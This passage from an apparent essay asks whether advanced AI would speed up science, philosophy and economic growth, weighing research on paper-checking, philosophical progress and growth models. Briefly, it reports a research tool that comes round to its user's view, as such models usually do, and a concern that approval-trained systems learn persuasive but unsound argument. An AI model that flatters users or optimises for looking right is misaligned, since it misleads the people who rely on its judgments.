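Before AI, 500 sound papers got through, and only the third system lets more through. The fourth catches as many bad papers as the third but rejects too many sound ones. Litvak's test left out such false alarms, so it would not show this difference.

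The checker also needs access to a paper's data and code. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share theirs, which found that in 93 percent of cases they never did. A journal could refuse to consider a paper until its code runs with its data on the journal's own computers. This would take honest authors a few hours and would give AI the kind of material it has checked best. Litvak's pooled result shows that using several different models also helps, whereas two reviewers who consult the same model provide little more than one opinion.

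Someone also has to act on the errors. R&D World describes an analysis that found 2,810 papers with invented references, including 28 clinical trials. Journals had corrected or retracted only 1.6 percent of the papers, and none because of the references. Finding invented references is one of the easiest jobs to automate, so a lack of checking tools doesn't explain why so few were corrected or retracted.

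Formal proof in Lean meets most of these conditions. If every mathematician submitted proofs in Lean, errors would add little to reviewers' work, however many proofs arrived. But most of science has no equivalent, and formal proof wouldn't have helped with Thurston's foliations. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told RMF24 that he can no longer go through each day's new mathematics papers without AI tools to pick out the best. He added that correctness is not the only issue, because AI is sometimes very poor at helping people understand.

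AI might become good at teaching people its own results. To test this, researchers could give one group of graduate students a long machine-written proof and another group the same proof with an AI tutor, then set both groups a related problem that neither has seen. Error-detection scores don't measure how well AI teaches. Teaching would also matter less if machine researchers could build on results that no person had understood. They might be able to do this in drug design, where a patient can benefit from a medicine that nobody fully understands.

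## Whether machines could speed up philosophy

Bostrom expects machines smarter than humans to be better at philosophical thinking as well as science. Mathematicians can use a computer to check a machine's proof even when they can't follow it, but philosophers have no such check and don't agree on what would count as progress in their subject.

### What counts as progress

Philosophy does badly on the most obvious measure of progress, which is agreement. In "Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?" (2015), David Chalmers argued that philosophers have not, as a group, converged much on the truth about the big questions. Philosophy Now's *The P Word* describes his example from the philosophy of mind. Physicalists, who now tend to believe that consciousness is identical to brain activity, are still arguing with dualists centuries after Hobbes and Descartes. Physicists also disagree about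 their newest theories, but they have a large body of older theory that nobody disputes.

Philosophers can also agree on a mistake. Most philosophers of mind are now physicalists, and Chalmers thinks they are probably wrong. If an AI system persuaded the remaining dualists to become physicalists, a survey would show great progress, but Chalmers would say the field had got worse.

Dietrich (2011) goes much further in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, claiming that philosophy is exactly where the Pre-Socratics left it, apart from a modern veneer of logic and language. He compares colleagues who deny this to patients with anosognosia, a condition that stops people from recognising that anything is wrong with them.

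Other philosophers measure progress differently. Agnes Callard, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agnes Callard on why there is progress in philosophy* (2018), asks whether someone who wants to do philosophy is better placed today than 100 or 1,000 years ago, and thinks the answer is clearly yes. A student now inherits sharper distinctions and better arguments, even if her teachers disagree about where the arguments lead. She can also learn from errors that philosophers have abandoned. Logical positivism, for example, held roughly that a statement is meaningless unless it is true by definition or can be tested by observation. It once had serious defenders and now has very few.

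Some philosophers doubt that results are the main point of philosophy. The journal *Ethics* seems to prefer papers that people write without AI. In *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, the psychologist Paul Bloom describes an argument among philosophers about this policy. Some of them likened their subject to a conversation or a game, and one said he would no more use AI in his papers than look up the answer to the day's Wordle. Bloom replies that nobody would respect a cancer researcher who refused help that improved her work. If philosophy is like a word puzzle, where the point is to solve it yourself, a machine can't speed it up, but Bostrom clearly had results in mind.

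Whether cleverer machines would help also depends on why philosophers disagree. The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that philosophical problems have solutions that humans can't reach. Wilson Quarterly reports that he compares humans to dogs, which understand only a little of what goes on around them. If McGinn is right, a machine with a different kind of mind might find the solutions, though people might not understand them. Chris Daly, as summarised in Los Thunderlads' *Philosophy and Progress*, finds this sort of explanation too convenient, because it puts the solutions out of reach but nothing else in philosophy. Dietrich thinks instead that clashing points of view are unavoidable in philosophy, in which case greater intelligence would produce better-defended views that still clash.

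### The case for a large speed-up

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog expects philosophy to speed up more than the experimental sciences once there are very large numbers of capable AI systems, because philosophers do not need to run experiments. They can, for example, work out the right choice in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational decisions, by reasoning alone. Benjamin Jones's model of bottlenecks also allows large speed-ups in subjects that do not need experiments. But if judging arguments takes a fifth of philosophers' working time, and people have to go on doing it themselves, the model limits the speed-up to 25 times at θ = −1.

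Machines could also be far more thorough. Suppose a philosopher proposes a definition of causation and wants to test it on 500 cases from the literature, with 20 variations of each. At half an hour per check, the 10,000 checks would take her about two and a half years of full-time work. A few thousand AI agents could finish them overnight and repeat them after every revision. This would cover all the objections people have already thought of, which is more than any philosopher manages, but not new ones.

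Louis Vervoort argues in a recent book that language models are already very good at mapping the existing solutions to a problem. According to Oliver Laas in *filosoofia automatiseerimisest*, Vervoort expects them to take over more and more of the next step, building a single consistent theory, such as one that reconciles causation with both science and the belief that people are responsible for what they freely choose. Laas objects that philosophers also create problems and new ways of seeing the world. He thinks it is an open question whether a model could found a school of thought that doesn't follow from its training data. Clay and Ontiveros, writing in the journal *Metaphilosophy*, are more optimistic and think AI could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did.

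Bentham's Bulldog also argues from human evolution. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, not skill at metaphysics, yet people acquired some philosophical knowledge. AI developers could aim for philosophical skill directly, so he thinks they should be able to do better than evolution did. He estimates a roughly 60 percent chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

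This argument works only if humans have philosophical knowledge about difficult questions, and he concedes that people disagree about which answers they know. One of his examples is that "thirding" is correct in the Sleeping Beauty problem, a probability puzzle that still divides philosophers. His case is stronger for discarded errors such as positivism.

### Wei Dai's doubts

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, describes the difficulty in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, a 2019 post. He describes philosophy as what people do with questions that they have no established method for answering. A proof ends a debate in mathematics, perhaps after another round or two of finding and fixing flaws. He suggests that there may be no limit to how many rounds of argument and counterargument a philosophical debate could need.

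He compares philosophy to a kind of theoretical computer that can change its answer as often as it likes. The computer solves a problem if it eventually reaches the right answer and never changes it again. Someone watching it can't tell whether the answer on the screen is the final one. If philosophy works like this, a machine that argues a thousand times faster will get through more rounds of argument in a year, but nobody will know how many are left.

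Dai thinks that training one model to score arguments and having another search for high-scoring ones would leave out too much of what philosophers do. Philosophers also come up with new ideas, and what they learn gradually changes both the ideas they have and the standards they apply. There is little training data on how they come up with ideas, and the gradual change happens inside their heads. The search could also turn up arguments that score well only because they exploit a weakness in the scoring model.

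In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compares philosophy with hands, which image generators used to draw with six fingers. Good pictures of hands were scarce in the training data, but anyone could see the mistakes, and developers could photograph more hands. Good philosophy is also scarce, but it is hard to recognise and slow to produce. Image generators have since become much better at hands, as his explanation predicts.

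Good philosophy is hard to recognise, and this is an especially serious problem for systems that developers train on human approval. Raters compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. When raters can't tell a sound argument from one that only looks sound, training rewards whatever makes arguments look sound. Dai worries that developers will end up with very persuasive systems and that people will have no defence against the systems' bad arguments.

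One commenter replied that models may become competent at philosophy by default as they learn from the existing literature and from human feedback. The commenter also argued that people would notice if a system was bad at philosophy and wouldn't hand decisions over to it, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The commenter's last point was that telling good work from work that only looks good is a general problem, which arises for economic policy too. Dai answered that he is very uncertain about much of this, but that such uncertainty leaves plenty of room for things to go wrong. He added that a country can probably recover from a bad economic policy, whereas people might use new technology to make their present values permanent.

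The comparison with mathematics is the weakest part of the reply. Reviewers could highly praise the work of an incompetent AI philosopher, whereas failed proofs would expose an incompetent AI mathematician.

Another commenter suggested building many models of philosophical reasoning and testing them against each other and against human reasoning they had not seen. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could start to trust them. Dai objected that every model might fail on a class of problems that nobody had thought to test.

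Bentham's Bulldog describes two further plans. In the first, philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether they reach conclusions the philosophers like. Developers use the grades to train better systems, which then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. Plenty of people can see that Derek Parfit was an excellent moral philosopher without being able to write like him. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed the blogger for Forethought, doubted that repeated self-grading would work as well as it needs to. The blogger admits that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree.

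The second plan comes from Carl Shulman. Developers would train several very capable systems to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and physics problems, and then ask the best performer about philosophy. This is a sensible way to eliminate bad reasoners. But suppose one system relies on moral intuitions about particular cases and another relies on general moral principles. Both could excel at physics, where moral intuitions make no difference, and still give opposite answers in ethics.

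### A machine's answer to a puzzle about population

Population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, shows how this would work in practice. One example uses three invented worlds, where a welfare of zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

| World | People and their welfare | Total welfare | Total after subtracting 10 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
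| A | 1 million at 90 | 90 million | 80 million |
| B | 1 million at 91, 99 million at 1 | 190 million | −810 million |
| C | 100 million at 3 | 300 million | −700 million |

B seems better than A, because the original million people are slightly better off and the extra people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because it contains more welfare and everyone has an equal share. It follows that C is better than A, although life in C is barely worth living. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion.

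Suppose a machine now proposes that an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above 10. (Philosophers already know this proposal, but imagine they didn't.) The last column of the table applies this rule, which ranks A highest. Then another machine finds a problem. Adding 100 people with a welfare of 9 lowers the total by 100, while adding one person in misery, at −50, lowers it by only 60. So the rule ranks creating one miserable person above creating a hundred people whose lives are worth living.

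A computer could check all of this arithmetic, as well as a proof that no rule satisfies every principle that seemed attractive at the start, but it can't determine which principle to give up. Philosophers will accept or reject the rule depending on whether they find its new drawback more bearable than the repugnant conclusion, and further calculation wouldn't show either side to be mistaken.

It took only days to confirm that the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis matched the original problem. For the population rule, the corresponding question is whether "better" in the formula means what people mean, or ought to mean, by a better world, which is what philosophers were already arguing about.

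Philosophers could look for indirect signs that a proposed rule is an advance. The rule might explain why the principle it rejects had seemed so plausible, or solve other puzzles its inventor didn't have in mind. Philosophers who disliked its conclusions might admit that it was the best version of the opposing view. It might also survive years of attempts to refute it. Machines could make those attempts much faster than people, but somebody would still have to judge whether an attempt had succeeded.

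Mathematicians can use a theorem without following its proof. But *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) notes persistent scepticism in philosophy about deciding what to believe on the word of experts. Many philosophers would presumably be at least as reluctant to accept a machine's answer on trust. Even a correct answer would then spread only as fast as people could work through the argument for themselves.

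On this evidence, machines could greatly speed up the discovery of options and their drawbacks, which counts as progress by Callard's measure. There is much less reason to expect them to speed up agreement.

### How well AI systems do philosophy

There isn't much evidence about how well AI does philosophy, and most of it comes from old models. The best-known experiment used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser trained it further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett (*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, 2023). They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, and kept the model's first four usable answers to each instead of picking the best. Then they asked 425 people to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

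The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing and the roughly 80 percent the researchers had expected. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants were close to chance. The model's performance was impressive for the time, but the experiment tested imitation. A model could pass by sounding like Dennett without producing any idea he hadn't already published.

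*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) raises a similar problem for later systems. It observes that language models are largely backward-looking, since their answers reflect the spread of opinion in their training text. Agreement among several models might therefore show only that they were trained on the same text.

The most informative test is a study of how well models judge arguments. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, reasoned that philosophers who disagree about free will can still agree that a given objection is bad. They collected 951 criticisms of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and the mind, and rated each criticism by hand.

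One of the texts contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The second premise introduces the moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. One critic mistakenly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only states what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three human raters scored this objection between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it devastating.

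Cooper and colleagues then measured how often models ranked two criticisms of the same text in the wrong order, giving more weight to errors where the human ratings were further apart. A perfect score would be zero, and random ranking scored 0.173. A version of GPT-4 from early 2024 scored 0.152, hardly better than random, while GPT-5, about a year and a half later, scored 0.080.

But the scores measure agreement with Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the criticisms. The researchers also warn that a model could score well by recognising writing style, because the long criticisms they wrote were almost always strong and the AI-written ones were often weak.

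Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. It lowered the error of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112, but both changes were within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where they can check the answers, and that the skill doesn't carry over. If so, the methods behind the recent mathematical proofs may do much less for philosophy. However, the two best judges in the study, GPT-5 and o3-pro, are reasoning models, and the researchers didn't compare them with versions that don't reason.

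A decision theorist who blogs as John Q (2026) tried a more realistic use in *Ravens and robots*, where he discussed a paradox of Carl Hempel's with OpenAI's Deep Research tool. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so seeing a white shoe should apparently make one slightly more confident that ravens are black. Most philosophers who have written on the paradox accept this conclusion, but John Q does not. He imagined a world with one raven and one shoe whose colours are independent, so that seeing the shoe's colour gives no evidence about the raven's.

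The tool argued vigorously for the standard view, told him that I. J. Good had published a more complicated version of his argument in the 1960s, and led him to refine his position. Eventually it agreed with him, as he says such models usually do. The references and objections were useful to him whether or not it agreed. But its agreement is poor evidence that he was right, because it might well have agreed with somebody who held the opposite view.

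None of these tests covers the models that solved famous mathematical problems in late 2026. Philosophy would also be hard to test in the same way. Epoch AI took its 68 problems from a catalogue of Erdős's questions, but Crooked Timber's *On the demise of Contemporary Professional Mathematics* (2026) points out that professional philosophy has no list of open questions that everyone considers important.

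Researchers could test models on the history of philosophy. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two short counterexamples to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, and most philosophers soon accepted that the theory was wrong. Developers could train a model only on text from before that year, ask it to find fault with the theory, and count how many bad objections it produced for each good one. A few dozen episodes like this would show whether models can find arguments that later convinced people. The episodes would have to come from the minority of disputes that philosophers have settled.

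## From faster research to faster progress overall

The history of human research already provides a test of Bostrom's third premise, that more effective research speeds up overall progress. The world has far more researchers than in the 1930s, but technology is not improving any faster.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

Computer chips are the best-known case. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that this doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the chip industry had therefore halved roughly every eleven years, even though each generation of chips gave engineers faster computers for designing the next.

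The decline is slower for the economy as a whole. According to a note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, research effort as Bloom and colleagues measure it rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while technology improved at a roughly constant rate. That is a little over four doublings, or one about every 20 years. If the number of researchers stopped growing, AI would have to double what each of them achieves every 20 years or so to keep progress at its present pace.

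Human research effort will probably grow more slowly in future. It has been growing by about 4 percent a year, but the world's population is growing by only about 1 percent, and the share of people who do research can't rise forever. On Bloom and colleagues' estimates, research effort that grew by 1 percent a year would eventually support productivity growth of only 0.3 percent a year. AI could therefore make a large difference and still leave progress no faster than it is today. In slides from May 2026, Charles Jones suggests that electricity, engines and semiconductors may have kept American growth at 2 percent a year when it would otherwise have slowed. He thinks AI may do the same, a view he calls pessimistic but possible.

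Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, attribute a substantial part of the decline to a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession expands, rather than to harder problems. Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort allows for such a fall only if pay falls too. But laboratories may have to raise pay to attract people better suited to other work. If so, pay holds up while average ability falls, and the measure overstates the growth in research effort.

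The distinction matters because harder problems would slow machines as well as people, but falling ability among researchers affects only people, and only while a growing share of the workforce goes into research.

### A one-off rise in research effort

The idea production function gives a way to calculate how much faster progress would be. Dividing both sides by A, the stock of knowledge, gives the growth rate of technology:

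growth rate of A = a S^λ / A^(1 − φ)

Bloom and colleagues estimate that 1 − φ is about 3.1 if λ is 1, meaning researchers don't duplicate one another's work. Suppose research effort S, which had been growing by 4 percent a year, jumps tenfold and then resumes its 4 percent growth. Progress is at first ten times as fast. It returns to its old rate once the denominator is also ten times what it would have been without the jump, which happens when technology is 10^(1/3.1), or about 2.1, times as advanced as it would have been.

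| Years after the rise | Growth of technology, per year | Level compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.9% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.3% | 1.56 |
| 20 | 2.2% | 1.78 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 2.02 |
| Long run | 1.3% | 2.10 |

The first decade would bring roughly 45 years of progress at the old rate. After that, the advantage would grow slowly, and technology would end up about 58 years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. People in the first few years might well think that progress had sped up permanently.

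The long-run figure hardly depends on how much researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.75, Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 1 − φ falls to 2.4, and a tenfold rise in effort still makes technology about 2.1 times as advanced. Ekerdt and Wu's explanation matters more. If average ability halved while measured effort rose twentyfold, effective effort would have risen only tenfold. The estimate of 1 − φ would then fall from 3.1 to about 2.4 even with λ at 1, and a tenfold rise in effort would eventually make technology about 2.6 times as advanced, though the extra growth would still fade.

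A lasting tenfold speed-up would require research effort to go on growing by 40 percent a year instead of 4 percent.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they define a century of progress as the progress the world would make in a hundred years if human research effort kept growing by 4 percent a year. With λ at 0.75 and 1 − φ at 2.4, productivity would grow by 1.25 percent a year, making technology about three and a half times as advanced after a century. To make the same progress in a decade, productivity would have to grow by about 13 percent a year.

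They calculate that research effort would have to rise at least 600-fold over the decade. An initial increase of about 21.5-fold would make progress ten times as fast (21.5^0.75 = 10). Growth of 40 percent a year for ten years, another 29-fold increase, would then keep it at that speed as the problems get harder. Without the initial increase, they estimate that effort would have to double roughly every year, which amounts to about 1,000-fold over the decade. Solving the formula exactly gives about 2,700-fold, because steady growth leaves most of the research to the last few years. The difference doesn't affect their conclusion, since effort rises ten-million-fold even in their conservative scenario.

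Their argument needs six assumptions:

1. AI systems will together be able to do almost all the cognitive work in research, and as much of it as human researchers do. They expect this within two decades, and perhaps within years.
2. AI research effort will keep growing at least fivefold a year for a decade after that.
3. A significant share of AI systems will work on research and not on other profitable tasks.
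4. The idea production function will still hold when research effort is millions of times greater than it has ever been.
5. Physical work, experiments and equipment will not hold research back too much.
6. Governments and companies will not agree to slow AI down.

The second assumption is based on trends up to early 2025. The computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and models were becoming about ten times as efficient each year. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many copies at a given level of ability every year. That is growth of 2,400 percent, or 600 times the 4 percent growth in human research effort. This faster growth matters little while AI does a tiny share of research, but at this rate the share would soon become large. Even if AI research effort started at one ten-thousandth of human effort and grew only fivefold a year, it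 would draw level in less than six years.

The efficiency estimate relies partly on prices. Running GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in late 2022, and less than three years later a model with a better score on a broad knowledge test cost about $0.04. But competition can also lower prices, and the cheaper model might be no better at research. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for some slowdown. In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer make training runs bigger once AI reaches human level, and the other trends slow by about 30 percent, which leaves growth of fivefold a year.

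The fifth assumption is the weakest. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some experiments must be done in sequence and that research needs laboratories as well as thought. But they expect machines to plan experiments extremely carefully, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. To allow for the remaining obstacles, they raise the required increase in effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which is still far less than they expect to be available.

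In Benjamin Jones's model of research, physical obstacles limit how much research can speed up. This allowance wrongly assumes that enough extra thought can make up for them. If two fifths of research spending goes on tasks that AI doesn't improve, research can speed up at most 6.25-fold at θ = −1, whether AI effort rises ten-thousand-fold or ten-million-fold.

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more pessimistic formula, in which the rate of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the rate. Effort would have to rise about 160,000-fold for the rate to reach ten times its present level. The decade would bring about 70 years of progress if effort grew fivefold a year, and about 130 if it grew 25-fold a year, as in their aggressive scenario. The formula also leaves out the growing difficulty of research,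 which would lower both figures. The forecast of a century of progress in a decade therefore depends on how progress responds to levels of research effort that nobody has observed.

### Institutions that keep their old pace

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect everything to speed up together. They point out that speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing down everything else. They imagine the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happening while people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Someone deciding what to do about nuclear weapons would have had a tenth of the usual time to think.

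They also imagine the Cuban missile crisis happening ten times faster. It would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote afterwards that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

Many institutions also work to fixed schedules. A government elected for four years would see forty years' worth of new technology in one term. If a safety agency took two years to write rules for a type of product, engineers would have the equivalent of twenty years to replace it before the rules took effect. AI advisers could help officials understand what was happening, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human brains and institutional timetables to keep limiting important decisions.

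Their main concern is that people would make worse decisions, but slow institutions would also delay progress. Discoveries could come ten times as fast while medicines were approved and new power stations built only two or three times as fast.

Fields of research would speed up unevenly, with mathematics well ahead of particle physics. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that slow fields can't hold back overall progress by themselves, because overall progress is an average. If half of all research didn't speed up at all and the other half went about 19 times as fast, the average would be about 10 times as fast. That average works for counting discoveries, but a theorem can't replace a drug for a patient who needs one. Economists who study growth usually assume that fast progress in one area makes up only partly for slow progress in another.

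### An economy of tasks that need one another

Jones and Tonetti build their model on this assumption. They treat the whole economy much as Benjamin Jones treats research, as a set of complementary tasks in which the slow ones hold back the rest.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, more of one task doesn't make up for any shortfall in another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value. Benjamin Jones uses θ = −1 for research, which corresponds to σ = 0.5, so Jones and Tonetti assume tighter bottlenecks than he does.

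If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ).

| Tasks that machines take over | Share of the economy | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 | Gain at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work (half of all pay) | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

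The gain of 19 percent from perfect and limitless cognitive labour is so small partly because "nothing else changes" means that the people who used to do the cognitive work produce nothing afterwards. If they and their equipment all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as everyone else, output would rise by about 78 percent at σ = 0.3. An accountant can't become an electrician overnight, so the gain in the first few years would probably be nearer 19 percent. Over decades, many people would retrain or choose different careers. The calculation also leaves out any new technology that the machines invent.

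The main evidence for a low σ is that computers' share of income in American business fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, because prices fell faster than use grew. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. A strong rise in the share as AI spreads would be a sign that bottlenecks are weaker than Jones and Tonetti assume.

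### What automation contributed in the past

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much of past growth came from automation. A firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The savings come later because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business, machines have improved faster than people by at least 3.6 percentage points a year since 1950. At that rate, a machine's performance relative to a person's roughly doubles in the twenty years after the switch.

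Improvements in machines add to growth in proportion to capital's share of income, which averaged 35 percent. Multiplying 3.6 by 0.35 gives about 1.3 percentage points of growth a year. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year, so the combined contribution of everything else, including people getting better at their tasks, was zero or slightly negative.

They then imagine that firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never given them a new task. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that further improvements hardly mattered. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42 percent. At least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

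If this is right, better machines produce lasting growth mainly by taking over new tasks. Research that only made machines better at tasks they already do would run into the same problem as the frozen economy of 1950. This qualifies the third premise, because the effect of faster research on growth depends on which problems the research solves.

The 87 percent figure is much less certain than it looks. Nobody keeps records of which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By its estimates, the automated share in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If automation actually happened half as fast, the minimum gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the data would be compatible with automation contributing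 almost nothing. They give no figure for lost growth in that case. The loss also depends on σ. It is at least 57 percent at σ = 0.1 and 134 percent at σ = 0.5, which means productivity would have fallen.

The estimate has also changed between versions. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti wrote that freezing automation would have eliminated "essentially all" of the growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's contribution at around half. The 87 percent figure comes from the late March version. Automation was plausibly important, but the numbers are still too unsettled to support a precise forecast.

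### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti base their simulations of the future on these estimates. If machines improve at the rate they have in American business as a whole, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. (These two figures don't quite fit together. If growth rose steadily to 2.5 percent in 2075, incomes would be only about 7 percent ahead in 2060, so the simulated economy presumably gets there sooner.)

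In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. No real economy could have infinite income, so this result means that growth becomes faster than the model can describe. If people must always do some small share of essential tasks, growth instead eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks.

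The date of 2060 comes from a simulation that starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, which did not happen in the United States. The result is better read as an explosion about 40 years after machines everywhere start to improve that fast.

The forecasts are also changing. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a July post on Peter McCluskey's blog Bayesian Investor, cites 13 percent growth by 2040 in the fast case, as do Jones's slides from May. McCluskey also gives σ as 0.2 instead of 0.3. A lower σ means tighter bottlenecks, which alone should slow growth, so something else in the newer version must speed it up. The slower case has hardly changed.

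Even with a slow start, Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. His example of a slow transformation is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after the early robot-car races.

### Objections to the slow forecast

McCluskey expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He thinks Jones and Tonetti's model would produce roughly the same forecast if they used his assumptions. The main difference is when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. On Bayesian Investor, he puts this at around 2030, and he thinks the slow forecast implies the 2040s or later.

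He argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when what a system learned on one task began to help it with others. His best point is that the industry data Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from this change or whether the long historical trend has recently ended.

McCluskey's case for robots is weaker. He argues that the rapid progress on cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones, since robots can now learn general skills and mostly need more computing power, more data and ordinary hardware engineering. But building and testing hardware takes time, as does collecting data from robots working in real buildings. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, including rewiring a renovated house and caring for a confused patient at night. McCluskey expects machines to surpass people by about 2030 at whichever of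 these tasks matter for growth.

McCluskey's further claim that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck goes too far. If energy became the scarce input, σ would still determine how much the shortage reduced output. But an energy shortage could ease faster than a labour shortage, since machines can build power stations much faster than people can raise and train more people.

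One of Coey's objections to the model itself is that it assumes each new idea improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. He expects inventors to concentrate on the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. But inventors have always had this incentive, and the historical pace of automation already reflects it. The objection therefore holds only if AI makes the incentive easier to act on, for example by helping engineers automate jobs they previously couldn't.

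Coey also questions whether λ and φ will stay the same. AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, and avoid duplicating one another's work, which would raise λ. Jones and Tonetti set φ at −2, which means technology gets steadily harder to improve. If AI raised φ to −1 with λ still at 1, a tenfold rise in research effort would eventually make technology 3.2 times as advanced instead of 2.2 times. Coey more or less admits that he has only anecdotes to support such a change, but the historical estimates can't rule it out.

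His suggestion of a separate stock of "digital workers" points to the biggest difference between the two sides. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research gets a fixed share of output, so research effort can grow only as fast as the economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research effort to grow at least fivefold a year, because AI systems are becoming cheaper and more numerous far faster than the economy is growing. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out that possibility, so their slow forecast doesn't refute it. The model also leaves out a faster loop in which AI research improves AI itself.

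### Comparing the forecasts

Jones and Tonetti cite two estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth in total factor productivity over the coming decade. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that it would add less than 0.1 percentage points. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points. Over ten years, AI would raise productivity by about 1 percent on the first estimate and 7 percent on the second.

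| Forecast | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 points a year of extra productivity growth for a decade | Modest effects of AI within the decade |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year of extra productivity growth for a decade | Different empirical choices from Acemoglu's |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 | Machines improve as they have in American business since 1950 |
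| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Infinite income by about 2060 | All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, and people keep no essential tasks |
| Bayesian Investor | Growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 | Robots match typical human workers by about 2030 |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | A century of technological progress in under ten years | AI research effort grows at least fivefold a year after matching that of humans |

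Acemoglu's estimate differs from Aghion and Bunel's by a factor of at least seven, although both concern the same decade and the same measure. The last row of the table can't be compared directly with the three above it, because it is about technology and they are about income.

A rough calculation shows to what extent the forecasts for technology and income could both be right. Suppose AI delivers a century of progress in a decade for half of the economy's tasks, making them three and a half times as productive, while the other half doesn't improve. At σ = 0.3, output rises over the decade by about 32 percent if workers and equipment stay where they are, and by about 64 percent if they can move freely between tasks. That is 3 to 5 percent growth a year from technology alone. If it came on top of ordinary investment, it would be the fastest sustained growth in US history, but it is far below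 the 13 percent a year that would result if every task improved equally.

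## When machine researchers improve machine researchers

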